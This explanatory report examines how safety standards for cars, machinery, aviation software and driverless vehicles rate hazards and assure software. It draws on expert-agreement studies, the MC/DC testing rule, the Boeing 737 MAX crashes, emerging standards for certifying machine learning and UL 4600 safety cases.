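| 4 | yes | two levels from lowest to highest | A, A, A |

Without rules, experts who knew the standard well gave the same collision anything from no safety grade to level C. Adding rules did not clearly improve agreement. Rounds two and three are the best comparison, because the same groups took part in both and only the rules were new. The gap between the highest and lowest grades shrank from three levels to two for the collision, but grew from one to two for the braking.

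All three tables had rated the collision's severity S3 in round two, but with the rules, two chose S2 and one chose S3. Under the rules, a collision with a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h is rated S2 if the pedestrian is moving at less than 2 km/h, and S3 if the pedestrian is walking at up to 6 km/h. Two tables could therefore follow the rules exactly and still disagree if one pictured a pedestrian standing still and the other pictured one walking.

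Controllability ratings also varied more once the experts had rules. Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because they and other specialists expected everyone to choose E4. Experts at different tables still disagreed about exposure, and for the collision they disagreed about it more than about anything else.

All three tables agreed on level A in round four, but they did not agree on the ratings behind it. Two rated the severity of the braking S1 and the third rated it S2, so the third must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did. The experts had also spent 75 minutes on the same two events by then, and no comparison group went through all four rounds without rules, so discussion may have contributed as much to the agreement as the rules did.

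Khastgir and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to their own materials. To save time, they had used a shortened rule-set that left out the type of collision and the slope of the road, and the experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Experts at two tables thought the rules made the process more objective, but those at the third disagreed because the rules were open to interpretation. Experts at one table also reported that people from different cultures understood severity and exposure differently. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that rules could improve reliability if they came with more context, examples and training, but acknowledge that the ratings may never fully converge. Their study doesn't test whether any of the ratings was correct. It is good evidence that qualified experts can disagree widely, but with only three tables and two events, it provides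 little evidence about how to prevent that.

### Asking drivers instead of experts

Controllability ought to be the easiest rating to check because its classes are percentages of people. A carmaker could put ordinary drivers in a simulator, trigger the fault and count how many avoid a crash. If n drivers all succeed, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the true share is at least p when

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

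This takes 29 drivers without a failure for the 90% that C2 requires, and 299 for the 99% that C1 requires. RESPONSE 3, an industry code of practice for driver assistance systems, calls for only 20 drivers to show C2, which supports a figure of about 85%. A large carmaker has many faults and situations to check, so the code also allows a panel of experts to judge controllability.

In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, a study at BMW, Galaske, Farid and Bengler (2014) tested whether such panels do better than ordinary drivers. They put 19 BMW employees with experience of controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance into a simulator. In some scenes, the steering pulled to the right on a straight road. In others, a car that had been driving itself signalled the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead, and oncoming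 traffic blocked any way around it. Everyone drove through four scenes twice and rated how disturbing each was.

Galaske and colleagues expected the experts to agree with each other more than the ordinary drivers did, since there should be only one correct judgement, but the spread of ratings differed significantly between the two groups in only one of the eight scenes. The experts' typical rating was higher, meaning more pessimistic, in all eight scenes, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. Repeating the scenes affected both groups about equally.

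Galaske and colleagues suggest that a tendency to see more danger could help weed out bad designs early. But the experts all came from one company, and the study compared their opinions with other opinions rather than with the share of drivers who would have crashed. It gives no reason to think that a small panel of experts can replace a larger group of drivers. One response is to structure the experts' task more tightly. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, by Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, offers a standardised scheme for rating how well people take back control of a car.

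### One hazard, two machinery standards

A larger experiment in Finland, Norway and Sweden covered machinery rather than cars, but used methods closely related to the ASIL table. Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, compared two standards. Under ISO 13849-1, assessors rate severity, frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm to get a level from a to e. IEC 62061 adds the probability of a hazardous event and gives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. Nineteen assessors, some of them small groups, rated nine hazards of diggers, loaders and lifting platforms, and 17 rated nine hazards around an industrial robot. All used both methods.

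For the mobile machines, the researchers could compare the answers with levels given for the same hazards in published standards. About a quarter of the answers under ISO 13849-1 matched, and about two-thirds came within one level. Three of the hazards show how far the assessors spread out:

| Number of assessors choosing each level | None | a | b | c | d | e | Published level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
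| A digger brakes unexpectedly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | none |
| A loader loses all steering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | e |
| A lifting platform slowly sinks | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | c |

The assessors' average was close to the published level for most hazards, as one would hope from Condorcet's theorem. But averaging can't help when nearly everyone leans the same way, as they did with the digger. The published example treats sudden braking as needing no special safeguard, while 17 of the 19 assessors wanted level c or d. The assessors may have been right, because the description mentions a bystander whom the digger could run over, and the published levels are illustrations rather than requirements.

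Malm and colleagues also found that assessors did better under ISO 13849-1 when the hazard description was easier to read. For the mobile machines, the correlation between readability and the number of matching answers was 0.90. With only nine hazards, this is far from conclusive, but clearer descriptions would be an easy improvement to try.

Even the same assessor often reached different results under the two standards. Across both experiments, the methods led to equivalent levels in only 152 of 299 pairs of ratings. The level was stricter under IEC 62061 in 97 pairs and under ISO 13849-1 in 50. Assessors judged severity and frequency almost the same way under both methods, and much of the difference came from the tables that turn those judgments into a level. Only three cells in the IEC 62061 table lead to SIL 1, and none are in the row for the most severe injuries. Assessors therefore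 reached SIL 1 in 13% of cases, compared with 42% for the equivalent levels under ISO 13849-1.

A committee can thus change a grade by redrawing a table, even if every expert's opinion stays the same. The machinery committees also treated deadly but unlikely events differently from the carmakers. Both machinery methods give at least a moderate level whenever severity is at its highest, whereas the ASIL table allows QM even at that severity.

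### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Even if better rules led all three of Khastgir's groups to the same ratings, those ratings could be wrong. The workshop's own rules seem to contain such a mistake. For a pod with strong brakes that is within 6 metres and one second of an obstacle, they give C2 at speeds below 11 km/h but C1 at 11 to 16 km/h. The faster pod is therefore rated as easier to control, even though a slower vehicle normally needs less time and distance to stop. Experts who applied the rules without questioning them would have agreed on both ratings. Khastgir and colleagues plan to check the validity of their rules with more experts, but they also plan to keep adjusting them until the ratings fully converge, which could happen while the rules are still wrong.

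If one team gives a hazard level A and another gives it level C, the disagreement alone shows that at least one of them is wrong. Finding out who is right takes evidence beyond the teams' own judgement. Traffic records could show how often drivers meet a situation, crash statistics could show how badly people are hurt at a given speed, and trials with enough drivers could show how many avoid the harm. None of the rating experiments compared the teams' ratings with such evidence. Even the "correct" answers for the robot hazards in the Nordic study were the judgement of two specialists.

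### The price of a higher level

Carmakers have a financial reason to prefer low ratings, because a higher ASIL means more work. Khastgir and colleagues say the industry always pushes towards lower levels to keep development costs down. They give no figures, but Malm and colleagues asked people mainly in the machinery business what a higher level would cost. On average, 61 respondents estimated that raising a control system from SIL 1 to SIL 2 adds about 80% to its development cost, and 62 estimated that turning an ordinary control system into a safety-rated one adds about 120%. The estimates varied widely, and managers tended to give higher ones than other respondents.

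Nobody in the rating experiments stood to gain from a low rating, and the assessors of the robot hazards rated too high more often than too low, so the experiments can't show how strong the commercial pressure is. But they do show that disinterested experts can rate the same collision anywhere from QM to C. A company that wants QM can therefore probably find a respectable argument for it, and an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith.

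Defenders of the standard reasonably reply that before there was a shared procedure, an engineer could simply declare a function safe enough. Under ISO 26262, the team has to write down S3, E3 and C2, and a reviewer who thinks drivers meet the situation every day can challenge the E3 without reopening the other ratings. The workshop supports this. Its organisers had assumed everyone would agree on exposure, and they discovered their mistake only because the tables recorded each rating separately.

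But somebody with the knowledge and independence to object must read the file. The best check would be for another team to repeat the analysis without seeing the original. Khastgir and colleagues dismiss this as impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff required, which seems too quick. A company could limit the repeat to hazards near a costly boundary, such as the one between B and C, where a one-class disagreement matters most.

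A car without a driver has nobody to correct a fault, so experts have little reason to choose anything but C3, even where they would once have relied on the driver. A part rated S3, E4 and C2 then moves from level C to level D, although the part itself hasn't changed. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) describes this as a growing problem for suppliers, who face higher development costs and can't easily reuse parts that have nothing to do with automated driving.

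### Hazards without a fault

The motorway example began with a broken control unit. Suppose instead that every component works as designed, but the software misclassifies a metal sign above the road as a stopped lorry. The car brakes just as hard, and the driver behind has just as little time to react. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case, because it defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

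ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, fills this gap. It concerns "functional insufficiencies", where either the designers failed to specify what the car should do in some situation or the car's sensors and software aren't good enough to do it. An insufficiency causes harm only when the car meets a triggering condition, such as the sign. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that tracked the front half of the articulated bus ahead, ignored the back half and drove into it.

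Under ISO 21448, developers use analysis and testing to look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, and improve the system until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. The standard leaves open how to make that judgment when nobody can count the situations that nobody has thought of. Koopman and Widen also object that the approach presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before the car goes on sale.

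Machine learning makes specification even harder. Engineers can check a line of ordinary code against a written requirement, but a neural network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, which may themselves be flawed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, gives guidance on this problem. Experts from industry and universities in 17 countries developed it, according to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the testing and certification company UL Solutions.

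ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for AI that malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for AI that works as designed but not well enough. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Developers have to plan how they gather, check and maintain data. They also have to derive safety requirements for the AI, test it, and monitor it once cars are on the road.

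ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own argument that its AI is safe. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. If a carmaker uses a neural network to detect pedestrians, experts still have to rate the severity, exposure and controllability of a missed pedestrian, and they may disagree about these ratings.

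ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), deals with the whole system that drives the car, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components. It covers Level 3 features, which drive until they ask a person to take over, and Level 4 features, which don't need anyone to take over within set conditions. Its guidance runs from design and testing to monitoring after release. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* reports that an engineering company that led the British delegation was among the firms that helped write it.

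ISO/TS 5083 also addresses a weakness in rating hazards one at a time. In practice, carmakers treat a vehicle as safe when no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to work out the combined risk. A hundred small risks could pass separately and still add up to a large one. Under ISO/TS 5083, developers define what risk they will accept from the driving system and then argue that they have met that criterion. The document gives worked examples of such criteria, but two developers could follow it and accept different amounts of risk.

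Both documents may soon change. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it, and marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

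## Software standards in aviation and the missing proof that they work

Aviation committees had to decide how to judge safety-critical software long before carmakers did. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published its first guidance in 1982 and the current version, DO-178C, in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. No law requires a company to use it, but in practice it is the main route to approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the regulations.

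Like the ASIL grades for cars, a DO-178C level determines how much work goes into the software, but it depends only on how bad a failure could be. Specialists assess the aircraft and its systems, list the ways each function could fail and classify the worst effect. They count a failure that pilots can easily correct as less severe, instead of rating the pilots' ability to cope separately.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must cover |
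|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 71 | every condition has its own effect on the decision it belongs to |
| B | hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | every statement runs at least once |
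| D | minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | no rule |
| E | no effect on safety | 0 | no rule |

An objective is something the team must achieve and document, such as the code's compliance with its requirements. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, although it also requires someone other than the author to check more of the work. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that no objective directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. Conformity with DO-178C therefore provides mostly process evidence, as does conformity with ISO 26262.

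### Half a million years of testing

It would be simpler to set a maximum failure rate and test whether the software meets it. Regulators do have a figure in mind. They want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, repeats one derivation of the number. Suppose an airliner model has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of the 100 failures should ever happen, each must have a probability below

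1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The trouble is demonstrating it. By the same reasoning that requires 299 drivers to show that 99% can control a car, a developer who wants 99% confidence needs t hours of testing without a failure, where

e^(−t/1,000,000,000) ≤ 0.01

That takes 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. If the developer then changes the software, the testing must start again unless they can prove that the change doesn't matter. The test inputs must also resemble what the aircraft will meet in service.

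Experience in service provides little evidence either. If one of those failures were ten times as likely as the target allows, the whole fleet would still have a 90% chance of never encountering it, compared with 99% if the software met the target. An airline could retire every aircraft after 33 years without such a failure and still have almost no evidence of whether the software met the target.

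DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software. Instead, the committee agreed on what developers should do. The best-known example is its rule for testing level A code.

### Four tests out of eight

Suppose a jet raises its spoilers, the panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, whenever this expression is true:

(A and B) or C

A means that the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, B that the wheels are turning, and C that the pilot has pulled a lever. Three conditions that can each be true or false make eight combinations. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

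| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: wheels turning | C: lever pulled | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | up |
| 2 | false | true | false | down |
| 3 | true | false | false | down |
| 4 | true | false | true | up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the spoilers respond differently, so A affects their response. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

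An expression with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC but 2ⁿ to test every combination, so the gap widens quickly as inputs are added. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of an expression with 36 inputs. Testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Expressions this large are rare. In level A software from five airborne units, about 81% of roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, and two had 36 or more.

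MC/DC catches mistakes that weaker rules miss. If a programmer forgot condition B, two tests could still satisfy level B's rule, one with everything true except the lever and one with everything false. The faulty code would pass both but fail test 3.

The rule also exposes code with no matching requirement. Engineers must write their tests from the requirements, without taking the expected results from the code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some part never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

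Passing is still compatible with a serious bug. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

A and (B or C)

The lever now works only when the wheels are carrying weight. The faulty code passes all four tests because the only test with the lever pulled also has weight on the wheels. The four tests also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The only other set of four tests that meets the criterion for the original expression replaces test 4 with one in which A is false and B and C are true. That set catches this mistake but misses its mirror image, B and (A or C). A reviewer might spot either mistake by reading the code, and a good tester would probably try the lever in flight, but 100% coverage doesn't guarantee that either mistake will be found.

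A worse problem is that the requirement itself could be wrong. On a flooded runway, the tyres can ride up on a film of water and stop turning while the wheels carry weight and the pilot hasn't touched the lever. These are the conditions in test 3. The spoilers stay down as required, so the engineer marks the test as passed, even though the aircraft would slide off the end of the runway.

### Who deserves the credit

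Aviation software has an excellent safety record, which may be due to its standard, DO-178C. Nine years after that standard's predecessor appeared, McDermid (2001), a computer scientist at the University of York, questioned in *Software Safety* whether there was evidence for the idea behind it, that risk varies with the level of rigour a standard prescribes. If it does, level A software should be less risky than the same software developed to level B. McDermid also discussed the advantages of judging software by evidence about the product instead of by the prescribed process.

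More than a decade later, Graydon and Holloway still found little compelling evidence that such standards work. Even for MC/DC, which accounts for one of the two objectives that separate level A from level B, they report differing opinions and little public data. They argue that the safety record doesn't prove the standard works, because something else may have caused that record and nobody has properly measured how closely conformity correlates with safety. Assessors differ in strictness, companies have used several versions of the standard, and the relevant accidents are very rare.

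Many other factors could explain the safety of aviation software, including skilled staff. Several participants in a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without their standards. Careful developers may be good at both following procedures and writing safe programs, in which case compliance would be correlated with safety without causing it.

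Conservative design is another possible explanation for aviation's safety record. Aircraft engineers try to ensure that no single failed part can cause an accident, so if a computer fails, a second computer or the pilots can take over. A bug may therefore do no harm, and the accident statistics would be the same as if it had never existed.

Airlines and regulators also learn from near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976, and a regulator can order repairs across a whole fleet. Under the FAA's guidance, anyone reusing old software on a new aircraft must check its history for safety-related problems and plan how to resolve them. Some of today's reliability could therefore come from later fixes to bugs that DO-178 did not prevent.

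Software can even improve the safety record through what it does, regardless of how carefully people wrote it. Graydon and Holloway mention the systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. If the accident rate falls after airlines install such a system, that is good evidence that the warnings help, but poor evidence that the procedure its programmers followed does.

Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that these explanations may partly describe how it works. An incompetent company will struggle to produce the evidence for level A, and a certifier who can refuse approval has the leverage to demand a safer design. The objectives also act like a series of filters, with a code review catching what a test misses. The reasons for particular objectives are easy to see. For example, test results are worthless if engineers lose track of which version of a program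 they tested.

But a standard can deal with every known problem and still fail because of an unknown one, and ten filters won't stop a defect that none of them is designed to catch. The reply is strongest as an argument against changing the current system, because dropping DO-178C to save money would be reckless if nobody knows which parts of the system keep aircraft safe. It is much weaker as an argument that the same approach will work for software unlike anything in the existing fleet, such as a program that flies with no pilot to take over.

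### What would count as working

Testing a standard requires first deciding what it is supposed to achieve. Graydon and Holloway found that standards committees rarely state a testable aim. ISO 26262, for instance, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, a claim no experiment can refute. They drew four possible meanings of "work" from the workshop's discussions. The table pairs each meaning with one possible study, using the research methods they discuss.

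| The standard works if it… | A study could… | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| limits the doubt about whether software is safe or correct | compare the defects that users find in software built to different standards | companies keep these records private and count defects differently |
| prevents particular known mistakes | count how often programs respond too late before and after a new rule about deadlines | new kinds of software fail in new ways |
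| makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | plant bugs in a program and see whether people trained in the standard find more of them | professionals are hard to recruit, and students may not resemble them |
| gives certifiers a tool to demand safer systems | survey certifiers about what they have refused and why | a survey reveals what people believe, which may be false |

Researchers also have to choose between studying the text of a standard, the way companies apply it, and the usual "recipe" of techniques for conforming to it. The text is easy to obtain, but DO-178C lets developers meet an objective by other methods if the certifier agrees, so two conforming projects can look different. Studying real projects captures those differences but requires companies to share their files. A study of the recipe might show that a particular mix of reviews and tests finds most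 bugs, but it would leave out any effect on developers of knowing that an outside certifier will check their work.

A more modest strategy is to test something that must be true if the standard works. For example, researchers could ask certifiers to interpret the same objective independently. If their interpretations differed as widely as the pod ratings in Khastgir's workshop, the standard would have a problem, whatever the accident statistics. If the certifiers agreed, the standard could still be failing for another reason.

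Researchers can also look for gaps in a standard's reasoning. The committee behind DO-178C published brief reasons for some of its objectives but no overall argument that meeting them makes software fit to fly. NASA later reconstructed the implied argument in a project for the FAA. Setting out the argument lets critics challenge specific claims, though a clear argument can still rest on a false premise.

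In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, a short paper for the same workshop, McDermid (2014) considered it infeasible to link standards to accidents and proposed testing how far a standard reduces uncertainty instead. He distinguished "essential" uncertainty, about whether the requirements are right for the real world, from "accidental" uncertainty, about whether the software meets them. A good standard should reduce uncertainty more than a poor one, and a higher level more than a lower one.

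To compare two levels, a researcher would write out the argument behind each and list what could undermine it. McDermid's example begins with the claim that tests based on the requirements, together with MC/DC, show that the software meets all its safety requirements. One doubt is that the program could still crash, perhaps by dividing by zero. A developer can reduce that doubt by having colleagues review the code or by using a tool that analyses the code without running it. McDermid thinks the tool is arguably better, but it adds a new doubt about whether the tool itself works. After working through the other doubts in the same way, the researcher would compare how much doubt remains at each level.

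McDermid suggests starting with an expert review, then running an experiment, perhaps with students, and finally using records from real companies. Each step is harder than the last, but a poor result in the review would make the later steps unnecessary. He suspects that some standards would fail, and names a European standard for railway software as an example.

This is a sensible place to start, because a review requires neither a crash nor a company's confidential information. But it relies on experts to judge uncertainty, so different reviewers might reach different answers, and all of them might overlook the same problem. In the spoiler example, moving from level B to level A would reduce the accidental uncertainty about whether the code matches the requirement, but not the essential uncertainty about conditions such as the flooded runway. An assessor who judged the levels mainly by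 how well they catch coding errors could miss this and conclude that they work well.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

DO-178C takes its requirements from an aircraft safety assessment, which other documents cover. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a fatal mistake made before the programming began.

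Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the 737 MAX handle more like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS responded to them as its designers had specified.

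Boeing had classified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, according to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, correct it with the usual controls and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure for a runaway tail. Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it hadn't simulated the failed sensor, which in a real cockpit also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

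The real pilots had to make sense of all this at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it without switching off the motor that moved the tail. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights didn't match Boeing's assumptions.

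Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar conclusion in their final report of October 2019 and also criticised the reliance on a single sensor. They found that the function did not undergo a more rigorous failure analysis because it was classified as "major". In the terms of the car standard, Boeing had overestimated controllability, and the resulting rating reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed the error.

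The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once. That makes the case more troubling than a simple breach of the rules, although it wasn't only an honest mistake. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation, when regulators' guidance assumed about four, and had considered the result catastrophic.

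MC/DC could not have prevented either crash, because testing software against its requirements doesn't check whether the requirements are correct. An experiment that exposed ordinary airline crews to a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms might have prevented them.

### When one test covers everything

Coverage is still a useful measure for conventional software, because programmers write what the software should do as decisions in the code. Very little of a neural network's behaviour is written that way. Its code multiplies each input by a learned number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. For example, a small network that recognises runways might multiply the brightness of part of an image by 0.8. If training had produced −0.8 instead, brightness would count against a runway rather than for it, but the code would be identical and the same test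 would still run all of it.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, since every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from the code how a network will respond to an image unlike those in its training data. Randomness isn't the cause, since a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input.

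SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE have been working on this problem since 2019 through a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). The committee's draft standard, which the two organisations will publish as ARP6983 and ED-324, adds a stage between designing an aircraft system and writing its software.

In that stage, developers define what the trained model and the processing around it must do, and under what conditions. They set quality criteria for the data, separate the training examples from the test examples, train the model and check its performance against the requirements. They must then make sure it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as on the more powerful machines used for training. DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the model. The committee calls the overall aim "learning assurance", meaning confidence that developers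 have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on data it hasn't seen.

This shifts the question to how well the test data represent the world, rather than how much of the code the tests ran. A camera system trained on dry runways could score 99% on test images of dry runways and still fail on wet ones.

The committee has kept the first edition narrow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, describes an edition that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. Developers can't use it for levels A or B, on which the committee has no agreement. It also leaves out human factors, such as how pilots respond when the system is wrong. The 737 MAX is a good reason to worry about that omission, and the committee is preparing a separate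 report on human factors.

The FAA has reservations too. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that it thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and show that it meets them. McDermid expressed much the same preference for product evidence in 2001. That preference is easier to justify for a trained network, because performance on well-chosen data is better evidence of the network's behaviour than a record of code coverage.

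Companies don't have to wait for the standard. Collins has already agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network complies with the regulations. The network recommends cruising altitudes, a use Collins chose partly because the risk is low. The network is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The FAA still required the full rigour of that level.

Agreement on the general standard has been slow. The committee took until April 2021 to publish SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews the problems that existing standards don't solve, and until December 2024 to publish a shared vocabulary. An SAE ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then invited public comments from August to mid-September through its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee missed its June 2026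 target for publishing the standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been anxious to have the standard in time to support its own rules on AI. It proposed the first of these rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on them. By then it had also extended its guidance to systems that could operate with no human present, well beyond what the committee's first edition covers.

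In early December 2026, the standard was still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December as the target for publication, with a committee meeting due on 7 December. Worked examples are due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

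## Safety cases for driverless vehicles

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer has to set out this argument, whereas NASA had to reconstruct the one behind DO-178C. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and British regulators require a safety case before they approve new defence, nuclear and railway systems. Since 2020, UL 4600 has set out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover.

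Safety cases suit driverless vehicles because nobody yet knows enough to prescribe one way of building them. A taxi in Phoenix and a lorry on a Texas motorway face different hazards, and their makers use different sensors and software. A committee can ask each developer to explain why its own vehicle is safe, rather than prescribe a single design.

### How UL 4600 came about

Underwriters Laboratories, whose standards arm is now UL Standards & Engagement, assigned a small team to draft the standard. The team was led by Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* and worked at Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers on the safety of autonomous systems. A panel of outside specialists then reviewed the draft, proposed changes and voted. According to an Underwriters Laboratories press release (2020), the panel included manufacturers, insurers, universities,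 state and federal agencies and a consumer advocacy group, with members from the United States, Europe and Asia.

Anyone could download the December 2019 voting draft for free, and people outside the panel submitted proposals and comments online. The first edition appeared on 1 April 2020. A second followed in 2022, and a 2023 update added guidance on driverless lorries. Anyone can propose a change at any time, so the panel doesn't have to wait years for a scheduled review. The panel now has nearly 40 voting members, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

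The panel probably moved quickly in part because UL 4600 leaves out the hardest questions. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't cover the ethics of deciding to release a product. An insurer, a carmaker and a consumer group could all vote for it without agreeing on how many deaths from a driverless fleet would be acceptable.

Some participants also had a commercial interest in safety cases. Edge Case Research sold safety advice to the companies that would have to write them, and a for-profit UL company that sells assessments had a seat on the panel. ANSI caps each interest group's votes, but this doesn't limit the influence of whoever writes the first draft. Koopman led the drafting and also voted on the result.

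### What the developer has to write

A safety case has three parts. A **claim** is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians at night". **Evidence** is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, analysis or records from the road. The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers often leave out the argument, because a large number of test results can look convincing without it.

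UL 4600 contains long lists of topics for the developer to consider, including risk analysis, the design process, testing, data, software tools and the people who interact with a driverless vehicle. The developer must address some items in every safety case, may omit others only if they can't apply to the vehicle, and may omit a third group after recording a reason. The remaining items are optional. The lists help engineers consider hazards they might not have thought of, such as mud on a sensor, before the vehicle encounters them.

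The developer can build the vehicle however it likes and use other standards for parts of the work. Most teams will use ISO 26262 or an American military standard for hazard analysis, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that Koopman last updated in 2021.

An independent assessor, who can be one of the developer's own employees, must then check the safety case. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor reports how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but the report doesn't include the contents of the safety case, which the developer can keep secret. The public may therefore learn that a safety case exists and that the assessor found no gaps in it, but be unable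 to read it.

### One claim about pedestrians at night

A real safety case covers thousands of questions, but one claim is enough to show how it works. For example, a driverless taxi might travel at up to 40 km/h on the lit streets of one city. Its developer might claim that at night the taxi detects pedestrians in its lane early enough to stop.

The argument begins with distances. At 40 km/h the taxi covers 11.1 metres a second. If its software takes half a second to respond and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs

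11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 18 metres

to stop. If it detects every pedestrian at 30 metres, it has 12 metres to spare. The developer then splits the main claim into smaller ones that engineers can check.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians by the time they are 30 metres away | 3,000 night-time trials without a miss | Did anyone in the trials wear a dark coat, use a wheelchair or lie on the road? |
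| It stops within 18 metres on a wet street | brake tests with a full load | How much further does it travel on worn tyres? |
| The trials resemble the streets where it will work | a survey of who crosses, where and in what light | What happens when a street lamp fails? |
| It slows down if a sensor gets dirty | tests in which engineers spray mud on the sensors | Does it notice dirt that builds up over a week? |
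| The other claims stay true after launch | a weekly count of late detections | Who can take the taxis off the road if the count rises? |

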